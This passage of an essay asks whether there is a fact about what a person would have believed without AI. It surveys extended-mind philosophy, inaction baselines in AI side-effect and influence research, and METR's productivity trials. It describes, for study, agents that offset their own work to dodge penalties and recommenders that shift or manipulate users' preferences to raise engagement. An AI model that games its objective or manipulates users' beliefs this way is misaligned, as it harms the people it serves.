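*The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* quotes four conditions from Clark and Chalmers for counting Otto's notebook as part of his mind. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can easily get at its contents, he automatically endorses what he finds there, and he wrote it down because he had endorsed it earlier. If the same conditions apply to the assistant, Ana's saved notes on what the charge would cost her might meet them. A new answer about asthma fails the last condition because she has never seen it before.

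Automatic endorsement raises a different problem. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that users should not accept a language model's output automatically, and concludes that a model used well is "consulted, not extended". If so, the argument applies best to people who accept whatever the assistant tells them. It would be strange if an uncritical user's borrowed opinions were more her own than the opinions Ana argued over for several evenings were Ana's.

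Clark is more open to the idea. In an interview quoted by Stephen Downes, he says he expects people to extend their minds routinely with more personalised AI. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, see a convergence between the extended-mind thesis and language models that look things up in outside documents before answering. That similarity in design doesn't settle whether any particular assistant is part of its user's mind. According to New Scientist, Clark also worries that people who extend their minds into online services become vulnerable if those services go down.

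Even if the assistant is part of Ana's mind, there is still a fact about what she would have believed without it, just as it is a fact that Otto would not know where the museum is without his notebook. The argument does undermine the further claim that the person without the tool is the authentic one.

### The objection from schools, books and newspapers

A critic could reply that people have never formed their beliefs unaided. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates worries that writing will weaken memory, and *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) notes that diagrams, notebooks and calculators took part in people's remembering and deciding long before AI did. Ana's grandmother learned to read at a village school, took her politics from one newspaper and met her husband at the library. If schools and print are removed from her life, the closest worlds tie and differ in what she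 believes, just as they do for Ana. Yet economists regularly estimate the effect of schooling, and their question is generally accepted as meaningful. If counterfactuals about a life without schools make sense, the critic could conclude, then so do counterfactuals about a life without AI.

The objection is right that AI poses no new kind of problem. But economists rarely ask what people would be like if schools had never existed. They ask how another year of school affects someone's wages in a society full of schools, and they can compare people who left at sixteen with people who stayed on. Few people would expect there to be an answer to what Ana's grandmother would have thought of the government in a Europe that never had schools or printing. The analogy therefore supports modest questions about AI, such as how another month with an assistant affects voters, but it doesn't help with the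 question of what someone would believe after a whole life without AI.

AI differs from schooling mostly in degree, including in how fast people adopted it. Mass schooling spread over generations, so researchers could compare places and age groups that had more of it with those that had less. About half of American adults were using chatbots little more than three years after ChatGPT appeared. This speed also helps researchers, because most people alive today remember life before chatbots and there are recent records of what they thought then.

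AI also has few suppliers. According to *Instrumental succession* (2026), a small number of powerful people and organisations are setting the terms on which humans and AI merge. This is again a matter of degree, since a national curriculum or a single state broadcaster also concentrates influence. It matters for the baseline because readers of one newspaper can be compared with readers of another, but an update to a dominant assistant reaches nearly all its users at once, leaving few unaffected users for comparison.

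An assistant also takes part in more of a person's private deliberation than books or other people do. A book can't answer a reader's objections. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) describes language models as a more intimate extension of human agency than any earlier one. A spouse or a priest can be intimate too, but few people can consult one about every half-formed thought.

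Of these differences, AI's adaptation to the individual comes closest to a difference in kind, at least from books and newspapers. We can imagine Ana without a certain textbook by listing its contents and removing them. No such list existed beforehand for her AI assistant, because its answers depended on her questions and each question depended on the previous answer, so her own curiosity produced part of the influence. Good tutors and old friends adapt too, so AI differs from people mainly in scale, because the same system adapts to millions of users at once. None of these differences makes a counterfactual meaningless by itself, but they make it harder to find a no-AI world close to the actual one, and easier for the nearest no-AI worlds to differ from one another.

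### Whether losing the baseline undermines the belief

If nobody can say what the younger Ana would have thought of the charge without AI, should she trust her opinion less? Philosophers have asked a similar question about upbringing. In *The Origin of Belief*, DiPaolo and Simpson discuss challenges such as "You only believe in God because you were raised in a Christian household" in connection with indoctrination.

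The philosopher G. A. Cohen questioned one of his own beliefs in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000). He had chosen to study at Oxford rather than Harvard. Most Oxford students, unlike most Harvard students, accepted a distinction between sentences that are true by their meaning alone, such as "bachelors are unmarried", and sentences that are true because of how the world is. Cohen accepted it too, but supposed that he would have rejected it had he gone to Harvard. This disturbed him because he had no reason to think that Oxford's arguments were better.

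Roger White distinguishes causes of a belief that are also good grounds for it from causes that are not. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives an example of the first kind: he believes that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. If Ana supports the charge because the assistant showed her sound traffic studies, the assistant's influence is part of her justification. If she supports it because the assistant repeated the word "fair" until it stuck, that influence caused her view without justifying it. She could know that she would have thought otherwise without AI and still not know which of these happened.

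Without the baseline, the younger Ana's critics also lose an argument. Cohen's worry had force because Harvard's graduates existed and he knew what they thought. Anyone who tells Ana "you only think that because of AI" is claiming that she would have thought otherwise without it, and if the no-AI worlds tie, that claim is not true. For the same reason, she cannot defend herself by saying that she would have reached the same view anyway. On Lewis's account, it is still true that she *might* have disagreed, which is a reason for some humility about most opinions.

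It is more useful to ask what a person would believe if she still had the AI but the facts were different. Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. If congestion charges did nothing for buses, would Ana still believe that they make buses faster? That depends largely on whether her assistant would have reported the bad results. She can partly test this by asking it about a city where a charge failed and comparing the answer with the published figures. Her confidence can rest on checks like this one, or on whether she still endorses the belief once she knows how she formed it, and neither requires knowing what she would have believed without AI.

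### Which questions about Ana keep an answer

Whether there is a fact about what Ana would have believed without AI depends greatly on how far back the no-AI world diverges from ours. If the assistant had been down for one evening, she would have gone to bed without knowing what the charge would cost her. If she had done without it from January until polling day, she would have read the leaflets and talked to her friends. How she would have voted is less certain, but her job, her neighbours and the city's proposal would have been the same, so we can sensibly speak of the chance that she would have voted against the charge. Both questions have answers, even if nobody has the data to find them.

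Unless one accepts Stefánsson's primitive facts, there is no longer an answer to what the younger Ana, born in 2022, would think of the charge if AI had never shaped her life or anyone else's. Adding detail would give the question an answer. For example, "had a treaty banned AI in 2022, and had she become a van driver" is much more definite. But whoever adds the detail is choosing the baseline rather than discovering it.

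Some broad claims about what a person would have believed without AI still hold for someone who has lived with AI all her life, because they are true in every no-AI world. In each of them, the younger Ana speaks her parents' language, dislikes being stuck in traffic and believes nothing on the word of an AI tutor. But her view of a particular road toll depends on her job, her friends and the arguments she happened to hear, which differ between those worlds.

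## How formal models of AI influence define the absence of the AI

Computer scientists who model AI influence have to define the no-AI world because their formulas need a term for it. Most use an inaction policy, a rule of behaviour for the AI that counts as doing nothing. The idea comes from research on how to stop a robot from breaking things while pursuing a goal.

### Three baselines for a robot that should not break things

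In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. If designers reward a robot for crossing a room quickly and forget about the vase in the way, the robot will probably walk through the vase. Designers can't list everything worth keeping intact, but they can charge the robot for any change it makes to its surroundings. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the robot's total reward at each step as

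task reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state),

where d measures how far apart the two states are and β sets how heavily the difference counts. The baseline state stands for the surroundings without the robot's interference. There are three usual candidates, and each resembles one of Ana's baselines.

The starting-state baseline is the room as it was when the robot began, like Ana's earlier-self baseline. But the world also changes without the robot. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a grid world where a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry customer, and the robot only has to reach a certain square. The customer eating the sushi counts as a change from the starting state, and with two of the three distance measures they tried, the robot took the dish off the belt to prevent this. An assistant penalized for every change in Ana's opinion would likewise do best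 by keeping her away from leaflets and friends.

The inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing from the start. It resembles the non-user baseline, because everyone else carries on as before. With this baseline, the robot no longer interferes with the customer's meal, but it may gain by undoing its own work, which researchers call offsetting. In another grid world, the robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Without the robot the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Under several versions of the penalty for deviating, the robot rescued the vase, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt, whereas with no penalty it behaved almost perfectly.

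Now suppose that Ana's assistant raises her support from 55 to 70 on the first of ten evenings by explaining the charge. With β set to 1, the assistant incurs a 15-point penalty every evening, or 150 points in all. It could avoid 135 of those points by persuading her to return to 55 on the second evening.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) removed that incentive with the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action only with doing nothing at that step. The assistant then loses the 15 points once. This resembles the AI-withdrawn baseline because each evening's comparison starts after the assistant has already changed Ana.

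Stepwise inaction can miss delayed effects. If the assistant persuades Ana on Monday to subscribe to a newsletter, her opinion on Monday is the same as it would have been without the advice. By the time the newsletter changes her opinion, the subscription is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues propose projecting forward from both the situation where the agent acted and the one where it did not, with the agent idle from then on, and comparing the two futures. For Ana, this requires forecasting how her views would develop without further help from the assistant.

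Repairs also don't reduce the penalty under the stepwise baseline. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, so that the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent shuts the door. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then shuts it. Similarly, an assistant that gave Ana a false figure would be penalized for the effects of the error whether or not it then corrected the figure. If the penalty counts changes in either direction, the correction would add to it.

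Doing nothing can also cause harm. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent driving on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing. Similarly, an assistant that stops after giving Ana the arguments for the charge leaves her without the arguments against it. Lindner and colleagues also distinguish an agent that does nothing from one that was never deployed, since an agent's presence can influence its surroundings. For example, Ana might leave a library book unread because she expects to ask her assistant about the subject later.

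Turner and colleagues observe that each baseline assumes that something already suits people. The starting-state baseline assumes this of the way things were, and the inaction baseline assumes it of the processes already under way. Stepwise inaction assumes it of the way those processes, including other people, keep adjusting to the agent. Choosing a baseline for beliefs therefore means judging which opinions deserve protection: those Ana had, those she would have reached by herself, or those she holds now.

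### A random feed as a substitute for no feed

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, applied a similar penalty to recommenders, the systems that choose which posts or videos people see. A recommender that maximises engagement over a long period can gain by making its users easier to please. Carroll and colleagues propose penalising it for moving users' preferences away from "safe" trajectories, one of which they call natural preference shifts.

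Ideally, the baseline would be the preference changes of a person who had access to all content and the ability to process it. Since no such person exists, Carroll and colleagues use the changes that would occur under a recommender that picks items at random, which they describe as an approximation to having no recommender. They then score the items a user chose under the real system by the preferences she would have had under the random one. If she likes the items now but would not have liked them under the random recommender, the real system has probably shifted her preferences.

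They tested the method on simulated users, using 10,000 ten-step histories to build and check a model that infers users' preferences from their choices. In the main comparison, the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users instead of on this model. The table gives averages over 1,000 histories.

| Recommender | Engagement | Score under initial preferences | Score under natural shifts |
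|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced the reinforcement learning system's engagement by about 30%, but the system led users to items that their original selves would have valued far more. The improvement in the last two columns was expected, because the penalised system trained on exactly those scores and the researchers had designed the simulation so that it rewarded manipulation. The experiment mainly shows that a recommender can respect such a baseline while losing a moderate amount of engagement, once somebody has supplied one.

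Only a simulation could supply this baseline exactly. Researchers can observe real users' choices but never the preferences behind them, let alone the preferences those users would have had with another feed. Carroll and colleagues knew both because they had written the equations that determined how their simulated users changed.

That knowledge let them find an error in the model they had learned from users' choices. The model scored the unpenalised reinforcement learning system at 1.28 under initial preferences and 2.05 under natural shifts, when the true values were −0.08 and −1.09. It still ranked the penalised system higher, but it got the sign of both scores for the unpenalised system wrong. With real users, they could not have checked these estimates against true values.

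### Removing the incentive to change beliefs

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate deliberately. They suggest political beliefs as an example. Their approach allows an AI system to affect delicate things but aims to ensure that it gains nothing by doing so.

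Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent hurrying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but the agent would have to push someone off the path and into the river. Farquhar and colleagues have the agent calculate its rewards as if the person stayed on the path whatever the agent does. Pushing then gains it nothing, so it takes the long way. In the same way, a news recommender would get credit for an article only to the extent that a reader would have clicked on it with the opinions they would have held without the recommender's influence.

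Designers therefore need an estimate of those opinions, which Farquhar and colleagues call the natural distribution of the delicate state. They offer three ways to set it:

- A policy baseline simulates how the person would have changed under a default system that the designers trust.
- A state baseline uses a rule for how such opinions usually develop, for example that they drift one point a month towards the city's average.
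- A fixed state freezes the opinion at a recorded value, which is reasonable if little would have changed.

They consider the policy baseline the most principled and the other two rules of thumb.

Farquhar and colleagues also state that experiments cannot identify these effects beyond a single time step. Suppose the first article Ana sees determines what she reads next, and that reading affects both her later clicks and her opinion. The objective then combines the reading that followed from the article she saw with the opinion that would have followed from a default article. No experiment can show the same person both articles first.

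Randomisation does not help to estimate even the average effect, because nobody in any group is in the mixed condition that the objective describes. An experiment could still measure the total effect of one recommender compared with another. To isolate the part of that effect that bypasses beliefs, researchers need further assumptions, which they can build into a simulation but cannot verify in people.

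Farquhar and colleagues tried the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. All three ways of setting the natural distribution slowed the drift in users' preferences, with little loss of accuracy. But preferences drifted even when the recommender chose articles at random, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw.

Farquhar and colleagues used a random policy for their policy baseline, and Carroll and colleagues used one for natural preference shifts. But if real people come to like what they see often, a random feed changes them too. It shows how they would develop under a recommender without a goal, which may differ from how they would develop without AI, for example by reading a newspaper and talking to friends.

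### Influence relative to an inaction policy

The most general definition comes from Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They argue that anyone who says an AI system influenced a person has to answer the question "relative to what?" Their model describes a person at each moment by a reward function, which gives her rating of anything the AI might do. Her reward function depends on her preferences, beliefs and emotions, so it can change over time. Its course while the AI follows the inaction policy is her natural reward evolution. A policy π influences her if

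P(course of her reward functions | π) ≠ P(course of her reward functions | inaction policy).

Any difference in probability counts as influence, so teaching someone arithmetic is influence just as lying to them is. Hájek's argument about chance does not affect the definition, because it compares probabilities, but the definition does require a definite inaction policy.

The paper's main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Ordinary Bob rates each exposure at −100. The first exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at +100. Suppose that doing nothing scores zero. Over H steps, a system that shows him conspiracy theories every time earns

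−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2).

That is −100 for one step, zero for two and +100 for three. A system that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Under the inaction policy he would have stayed as he was, so the conversion counts as influence.

Whether the influence is bad is another matter, since the converted Bob is delighted. Carroll and colleagues propose a cautious test, "unambiguous desirability". A policy passes if every reward function that the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction:

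expected reward of π, judged by θ ≥ expected reward of inaction, judged by θ, for every θ,

where θ stands for one of the person's possible states of mind. Converting Bob fails because his ordinary self objects. An assistant that corrects a wrong bus timetable for Ana might pass, since she would want the right one whether she supported the charge or opposed it. An assistant that campaigns for the charge would fail if a version of her that opposes it objects.

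Inaction always passes the test because it is at least as good as itself, and in Bob's case it is the only option that passes. Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that the test would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. Carroll and colleagues themselves call the test's conservatism its main drawback.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight possible objectives for an AI system. Three include the inaction policy in their formulas. The other five avoid it but have other problems. One of them judges everything by the person's initial reward function, as an earlier-self baseline would. If a user named Bob already believed in conspiracies when the system learned his tastes, the system would try to keep him believing in them, even if he later changed his mind by himself.

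Carroll and colleagues concede that the inaction policy is hard to specify in practice. They defend it as useful for theory, and add that designers should be especially cautious about influence in settings where the policy is hard to define. They also report that researchers disagree about which baseline is neutral when measuring how much social media algorithms amplify posts. Researchers have compared the algorithms with a feed in reverse chronological order, with other recommenders, with random recommendations and with no platform at all. Each is a reasonable meaning of "without the algorithm", but they can give different estimates of amplification.

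### What newer models have done with the inaction term

Later work has mostly kept this term. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts stepwise inaction for much the same reasons as Turner and colleagues, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends their penalty by adjusting its strength during use. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) reviews several baselines of this kind, including Kosoy's 2021 proposal to compare an agent with one that always leaves the decision to a human. That is a no-AI baseline only if the human does not consult another AI system.

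Kanwal and Tran are more open about the choice. Their "bounded influence" rule limits how far a system may move a person's expected preferences from where a reference policy would have taken them, at each step and in total. The reference might be minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. Suppose the limit per step is ten points, and in one step Ana would reach 70 with her assistant, 55 with minimal intervention and 64 with a tutor. Her assistant exceeds the limit by five points if the reference is minimal intervention, but is four points under it if the reference is a tutor.

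They leave the choice of reference as an open research question, and concede that a baseline of no intervention is insufficient where people's preferences already reflect harm such as addiction or discrimination. A human tutor is a more definite baseline than "no AI" because it specifies what replaces the system. But if the tutor prepares lessons with a chatbot, the baseline is no longer free of AI.

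### When the person's history already contains AI

Most of these models start with a person in some state and compare how she develops with and without the system. Suppose an older assistant raises Ana's support from 40 to 60 over two years, and a new assistant then replaces it and keeps her support at 60. If her support would also have stayed at 60 with the new assistant inactive, the new assistant's measured influence is zero.

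That is correct for the new assistant, but it doesn't measure AI's overall influence on Ana. The older assistant's 20 points are in the starting value of both courses, so they cancel out. Modellers could start two years earlier if somebody had recorded her views then. The younger Ana, who grew up with AI, may have no earlier adult opinion to start from.

Bob's example avoids this difficulty because doing nothing returns him to his ordinary self in one step, whereas Ana would remember what she had learned.

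How she would develop without the system is also hard to forecast reliably. The 2022 method of Carroll and colleagues uses records of people's behaviour under earlier recommenders to predict how people change, and it works best if those recommenders differed widely. If everybody has used the same few assistants since childhood, the records cover only people raised with AI, perhaps including what they do on an evening when it is unavailable. To predict how someone who had never relied on AI would have developed, the model has to extrapolate beyond its data.

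Earlier AI use can make the test of unambiguous desirability easier to pass. Carroll and colleagues restrict the test to states of mind that the person can reach under some policy of the system. Suppose that without AI, Ana would have become someone who insists on doing her own sums and would object to an assistant that does them for her. If years of help from earlier systems have made it impossible for her to become that person, the test no longer counts her objection, and the assistant could pass as a result.

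### When other AI systems fill the gap

An inaction policy normally stops only the system under study from acting. Suppose Ana uses assistant A and would switch to a rival, B, if A stopped working.

| Assistants available | Ana's support |
|---|---|
| A and B | 70 |
| A only | 70 |
| B only | 68 |
| Neither | 55 |

A influences Ana by two points relative to its own inaction. B's influence is zero, because she does not open it while A is working. Yet together they raise her support by 15 points. Both companies could truthfully report almost no influence and would comply with a limit of ten points per system. If the assistants became more alike, A's measured influence would shrink further, even though Ana would be no closer to the opinion she would have had with neither assistant.

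An inaction policy could silence both A and B, but neither company can run that experiment alone, and if Ana is never without an assistant, there are no records of what she does without one. She might also turn to AI summaries in a search engine, so the policy has to silence those too, and then the chatbots her friends consult and the software that drafted the leaflets. By then, "doing nothing" means an AI-free society, and modellers have to specify when the AI disappeared and what people used instead. Using a random feed as the baseline does not solve the problem, because it may pick from articles that AI systems wrote.

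The 2024 definition is still mathematically valid for any inaction policy that a modeller supplies. A company could use last month's version of its assistant as that policy and usefully measure what an update changed. But the result would be influence relative to last month's AI, and the definition does not specify which policy would represent life without AI.

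## Experiments that compare people with and without AI

An experimenter can take AI away from some people and observe what they do without it, whereas a modeller has to assume it. The experimenter should choose those people by coin toss, because people who choose to use AI differ from people who don't. Suppose AI has no effect on support for the congestion charge in Ana's city, and that curious residents score 60 for support on average and everyone else 40. If 80% of AI users are curious but only 20% of non-users are, users will average 56 and non-users 44. A survey would find a 12-point gap that AI didn't cause. With a coin toss, both groups would contain about the same share of curious people, so their average scores would be about the same.

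Random assignment can also create a group of non-users in a population that has none, but only if people agree to give up AI, do the work without it and don't use it in secret. Studies of programmers provide the best evidence so far of what happens when people don't meet these conditions.

### Developers who would not work without AI

In early 2025 the research group METR recruited 16 experienced developers who maintain large open-source projects, software whose code anyone can read and reuse. As Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, the developers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, which took two hours on average. Only once a task was on the list did a simulated coin toss decide whether its developer could use AI for it. The researchers measured

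change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1,

so −50% would mean that AI halved the time. The developers expected a change of −24%, and after the study they believed it had been −20%. In fact their tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from +2% to +39%.

In the "without AI" condition, Becker and colleagues banned generative AI tools but allowed search engines, even though some of these use AI internally. Since 93% of the developers had used language models before, the study had an AI-withdrawn baseline, meaning that it mostly measured how people who had already used AI worked without it.

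That baseline can shift while the AI stays the same. In a reply quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog, a member of the study team said that developers with a lot of AI experience might get worse at working without it. This would make AI look more helpful, just as Ana's lost skill raised the measured benefit of her assistant.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers (ten of them from the original study) and more than 800 tasks. The results looked quite different from those of the original study.

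| Group | Pay per hour | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | $150 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 returning developers, late 2025 | $50 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | $50 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero. A more serious reason to distrust these figures, according to *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026), is that more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason (METR, 2026). One avoided any task that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. Another, who was used to AI, said that working without it was "like trying to get across the city walking".

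When developers hold back the tasks that AI helps with most, a study underestimates how much time AI saves them. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to one hour each. All ten would take 40 hours without AI and 28 with it, a saving of 30%. If she keeps three of the four AI-friendly tasks out of the study, the remaining seven take 28 hours without AI and 25 with it, a saving of 11%. Random assignment still gives the right estimate for those seven tasks, but that estimate is too low for her job as a whole.

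Some developers also failed to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of theirs. This is worse, because it makes the two sets of completed tasks differ. If developers abandon the longest tasks when they can't use AI, the average time without AI looks shorter than it should. METR concluded that its estimates probably understate how much AI speeds these developers up, although the problem seemed to affect only a minority of developers and tasks. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

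The pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour could also explain the refusals, since developers might accept tedious work at the higher rate but not at the lower one. Based on its interviews and surveys, METR thinks that developers' higher expectations of AI were the main cause and that lower pay probably contributed. The follow-up can't separate the two effects because the pay, the tools and most of the participants changed together. An experiment that randomly offered developers one of the two rates could measure the effect of pay.

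If pay strongly affects whether people will work without AI, a control arm is still possible but has become expensive. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median participant said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it had to use an AI model to guess the salaries. It also warns that trials may become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI increases.

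### What METR has measured since

Even if every developer followed the coin toss, researchers would still have to decide which tasks to compare. METR (2026) illustrates this in a note on "uplift", its word for the productivity gain from AI. In its example, an engineer without AI spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four code changes, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a code change, so she now writes four documents and eight code changes a day.

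- Her old day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, a gain of 33%.
- Her new day's work would take twelve hours without AI instead of eight, a gain of 50%.

Under METR's assumptions, the gain in the value of her work is between the two. If AI makes code changes five times faster instead of twice as fast, the same calculation gives 67% for the old tasks and 200% for the new ones. The second figure is so high because nobody without AI would have chosen that list of tasks. Similarly, Ana had her assistant work out what the charge would cost someone who drives in twice a week. If doing this by hand would have taken her a whole evening, she would probably have skipped it, so the assistant didn't save her an evening.

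Much of METR's later work has no AI-free control arm. In the survey, participants estimated the counterfactual themselves, putting the gain in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times and the gain in speed at 3 times. METR is wary of such estimates because the developers in its 2025 trial overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. In an exploratory analysis, METR (2026) used transcripts of seven of its own staff working with a coding agent to estimate how much time they saved. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, which METR treats as a soft upper bound.

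Other estimates use the past as the baseline. The AI developer Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied standard economic models to this figure, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as before. Kwa inferred that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, but others at METR disagree.

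For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had far better access, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's team spent 11 weeks on internal data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. Because the baseline was the same company at an earlier time, METR had to judge how much of the acceleration came from AI and how much came from changes in computing power, staff and many other factors.

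METR returned to random assignment in November 2026 with a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Every participant had eight hours to make the same program run faster. Because researchers set the task, participants could not withhold tasks they would hate to do without AI. Nobody had to work without AI either, because participants were randomly assigned to use Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The design avoids the refusals by giving up the no-AI baseline, so it measures the newer model's improvement over the older one.

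### Control arms that use AI anyway

Some developers openly refuse to work without AI, but participants can also accept a place in the control group and then use AI anyway, which is one form of contamination. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports an online experiment in which 31% of the control group left the page during the task. The researchers found direct evidence of possible AI use for 6% of the group and suspected another 7% because their word counts had jumped abruptly. Some people in the AI group ignored the assistant they were given. AI use therefore differed between the groups by about 70 percentage points, instead of the 100 that full compliance would have produced.

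Most online studies seem to have much less of this. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated but Routinely Approved*, linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to their 712,930 submissions on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research. The workers had used ChatGPT for only 1% of the submissions, with no detectable rise over more than three years, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the cases. The true share of AI-assisted submissions could be higher, because about three quarters of the people who donated their histories also used other AI services. A short online study can probably keep its control arm mostly free of AI while it runs, but that doesn't establish that the participants were free of AI beforehand.

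People in a control arm may also use AI without meaning to. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that AI inside search engines makes a web-search control less "clean", and that participants in longer trials may turn to AI "after hours". Researchers can remove the AI from search, as in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), where the control group used Google with its AI features disabled and the major AI sites blocked. The researchers acknowledged that students don't ordinarily search like this. Their AI group had ChatGPT but no search engine, so the two groups also differed in access to search.

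Limiting a control arm to "2023 level online resources", a phrase STREAM discusses, also excludes newer AI, but it changes what the result means. Suppose participants in a quiz score 40 with the web as it was in 2023, 55 with today's search engine and its AI summaries, and 60 with a new model. The new model adds 20 points over the 2023 web and 5 over today's search engine. The 20-point gain measures how much the tools have improved since 2023. A company deciding whether to release the model would also want to know the 5-point gain, because people without the model will still have today's search engine.

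*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers specify and justify the control condition, which could be no tool, a placebo interface, an alternative tool or standard practice. These options were easier to tell apart before AI became part of standard practice for many programmers. A trial that lets its control group work as usual may now lack a no-AI baseline. The guidelines also note that many thresholds for dangerous capabilities refer to increases in human ability without specifying whether the humans in the comparison already have AI.

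### What it costs to correct for contamination

If researchers know how many people in the control arm used AI, they can try to correct for it. Suppose AI raises everyone's quiz score by 10 points, everyone in the AI arm uses it, and so do 60% of the control arm. If people would average b points without AI, the AI arm averages b + 10 and the control arm b + 0.6 × 10 = b + 6. The measured gap is 4 points. In general,

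measured gap = effect of AI × (share using AI in the AI arm − share using it in the control arm).

Dividing the 4-point gap by the remaining difference in use, 0.4, recovers the true effect of 10 points. But it also magnifies chance error. A standard error (the typical size of chance error) of 2 points becomes 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5 points, or 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 points at 95% contamination. The table's figures are for the case where each measured gap exactly equals its expected value.

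| Control arm using AI | Measured gap | Corrected effect | Corrected standard error | Rough 95% range | Participants needed to bring the error back to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 2 | 6 to 14 | as before |
| 60% | 4 | 10 | 5 | 0 to 20 | 6.25 times as many |
| 95% | 0.5 | 10 | 40 | −68 to 88 | 400 times as many |
| 100% | 0 | undefined | undefined | none | no number is enough |

The correction does not strengthen the evidence that AI has an effect, because it multiplies the gap and its standard error by the same factor. The measured gap of 4, with a standard error of 2, and the corrected effect of 10, with a standard error of 5, are both two standard errors from zero. The guidelines recommend a stricter threshold than usual for new claims about AI, equivalent to about 2.8 standard errors. The clean trial easily meets this threshold, but the trial with 60% contamination does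 not.

The correction also assumes that assignment affects scores only by changing who uses AI, which would be false if people in the control arm gave up because they resented missing out. It assumes that nobody reacts to being told not to use AI by using it, and that one participant's use doesn't affect another's score. The researchers must also know who used AI, but people in the control arm have a reason to hide their use.

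The arithmetic above also assumed that AI helps everyone equally. If instead the 60% who use it regardless of instructions gain 15 points each and the other 40% gain only 2.5, the average gain is still 10. But assignment changes the behaviour of only the 40%, so the measured gap is 1 point and the corrected effect is 2.5. That is correct for people who obey instructions to avoid AI, but far too low for the whole group. At 95% contamination, the result would describe only the 5% of participants who obey.

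AI use must also mean the same thing in both arms. If 60% of the control arm only glance at search summaries, and this raises each of those people's scores by 3 points, the control arm averages b + 1.8 and the measured gap is 8.2. Dividing by 0.4 gives 20.5, about twice the true effect of a full conversation. The guidelines recommend reporting the uncorrected difference between the groups as the main result and the corrected difference as a check. They also recommend tracking actual use with activity logs or screen recordings.

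### Persuasion compared with flip cards

Contamination is less of a problem in experiments on beliefs, because they are short and few people mind discussing a policy without AI for ten minutes. But the control arm still needs something to do during that time, so *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) had its control participants read.

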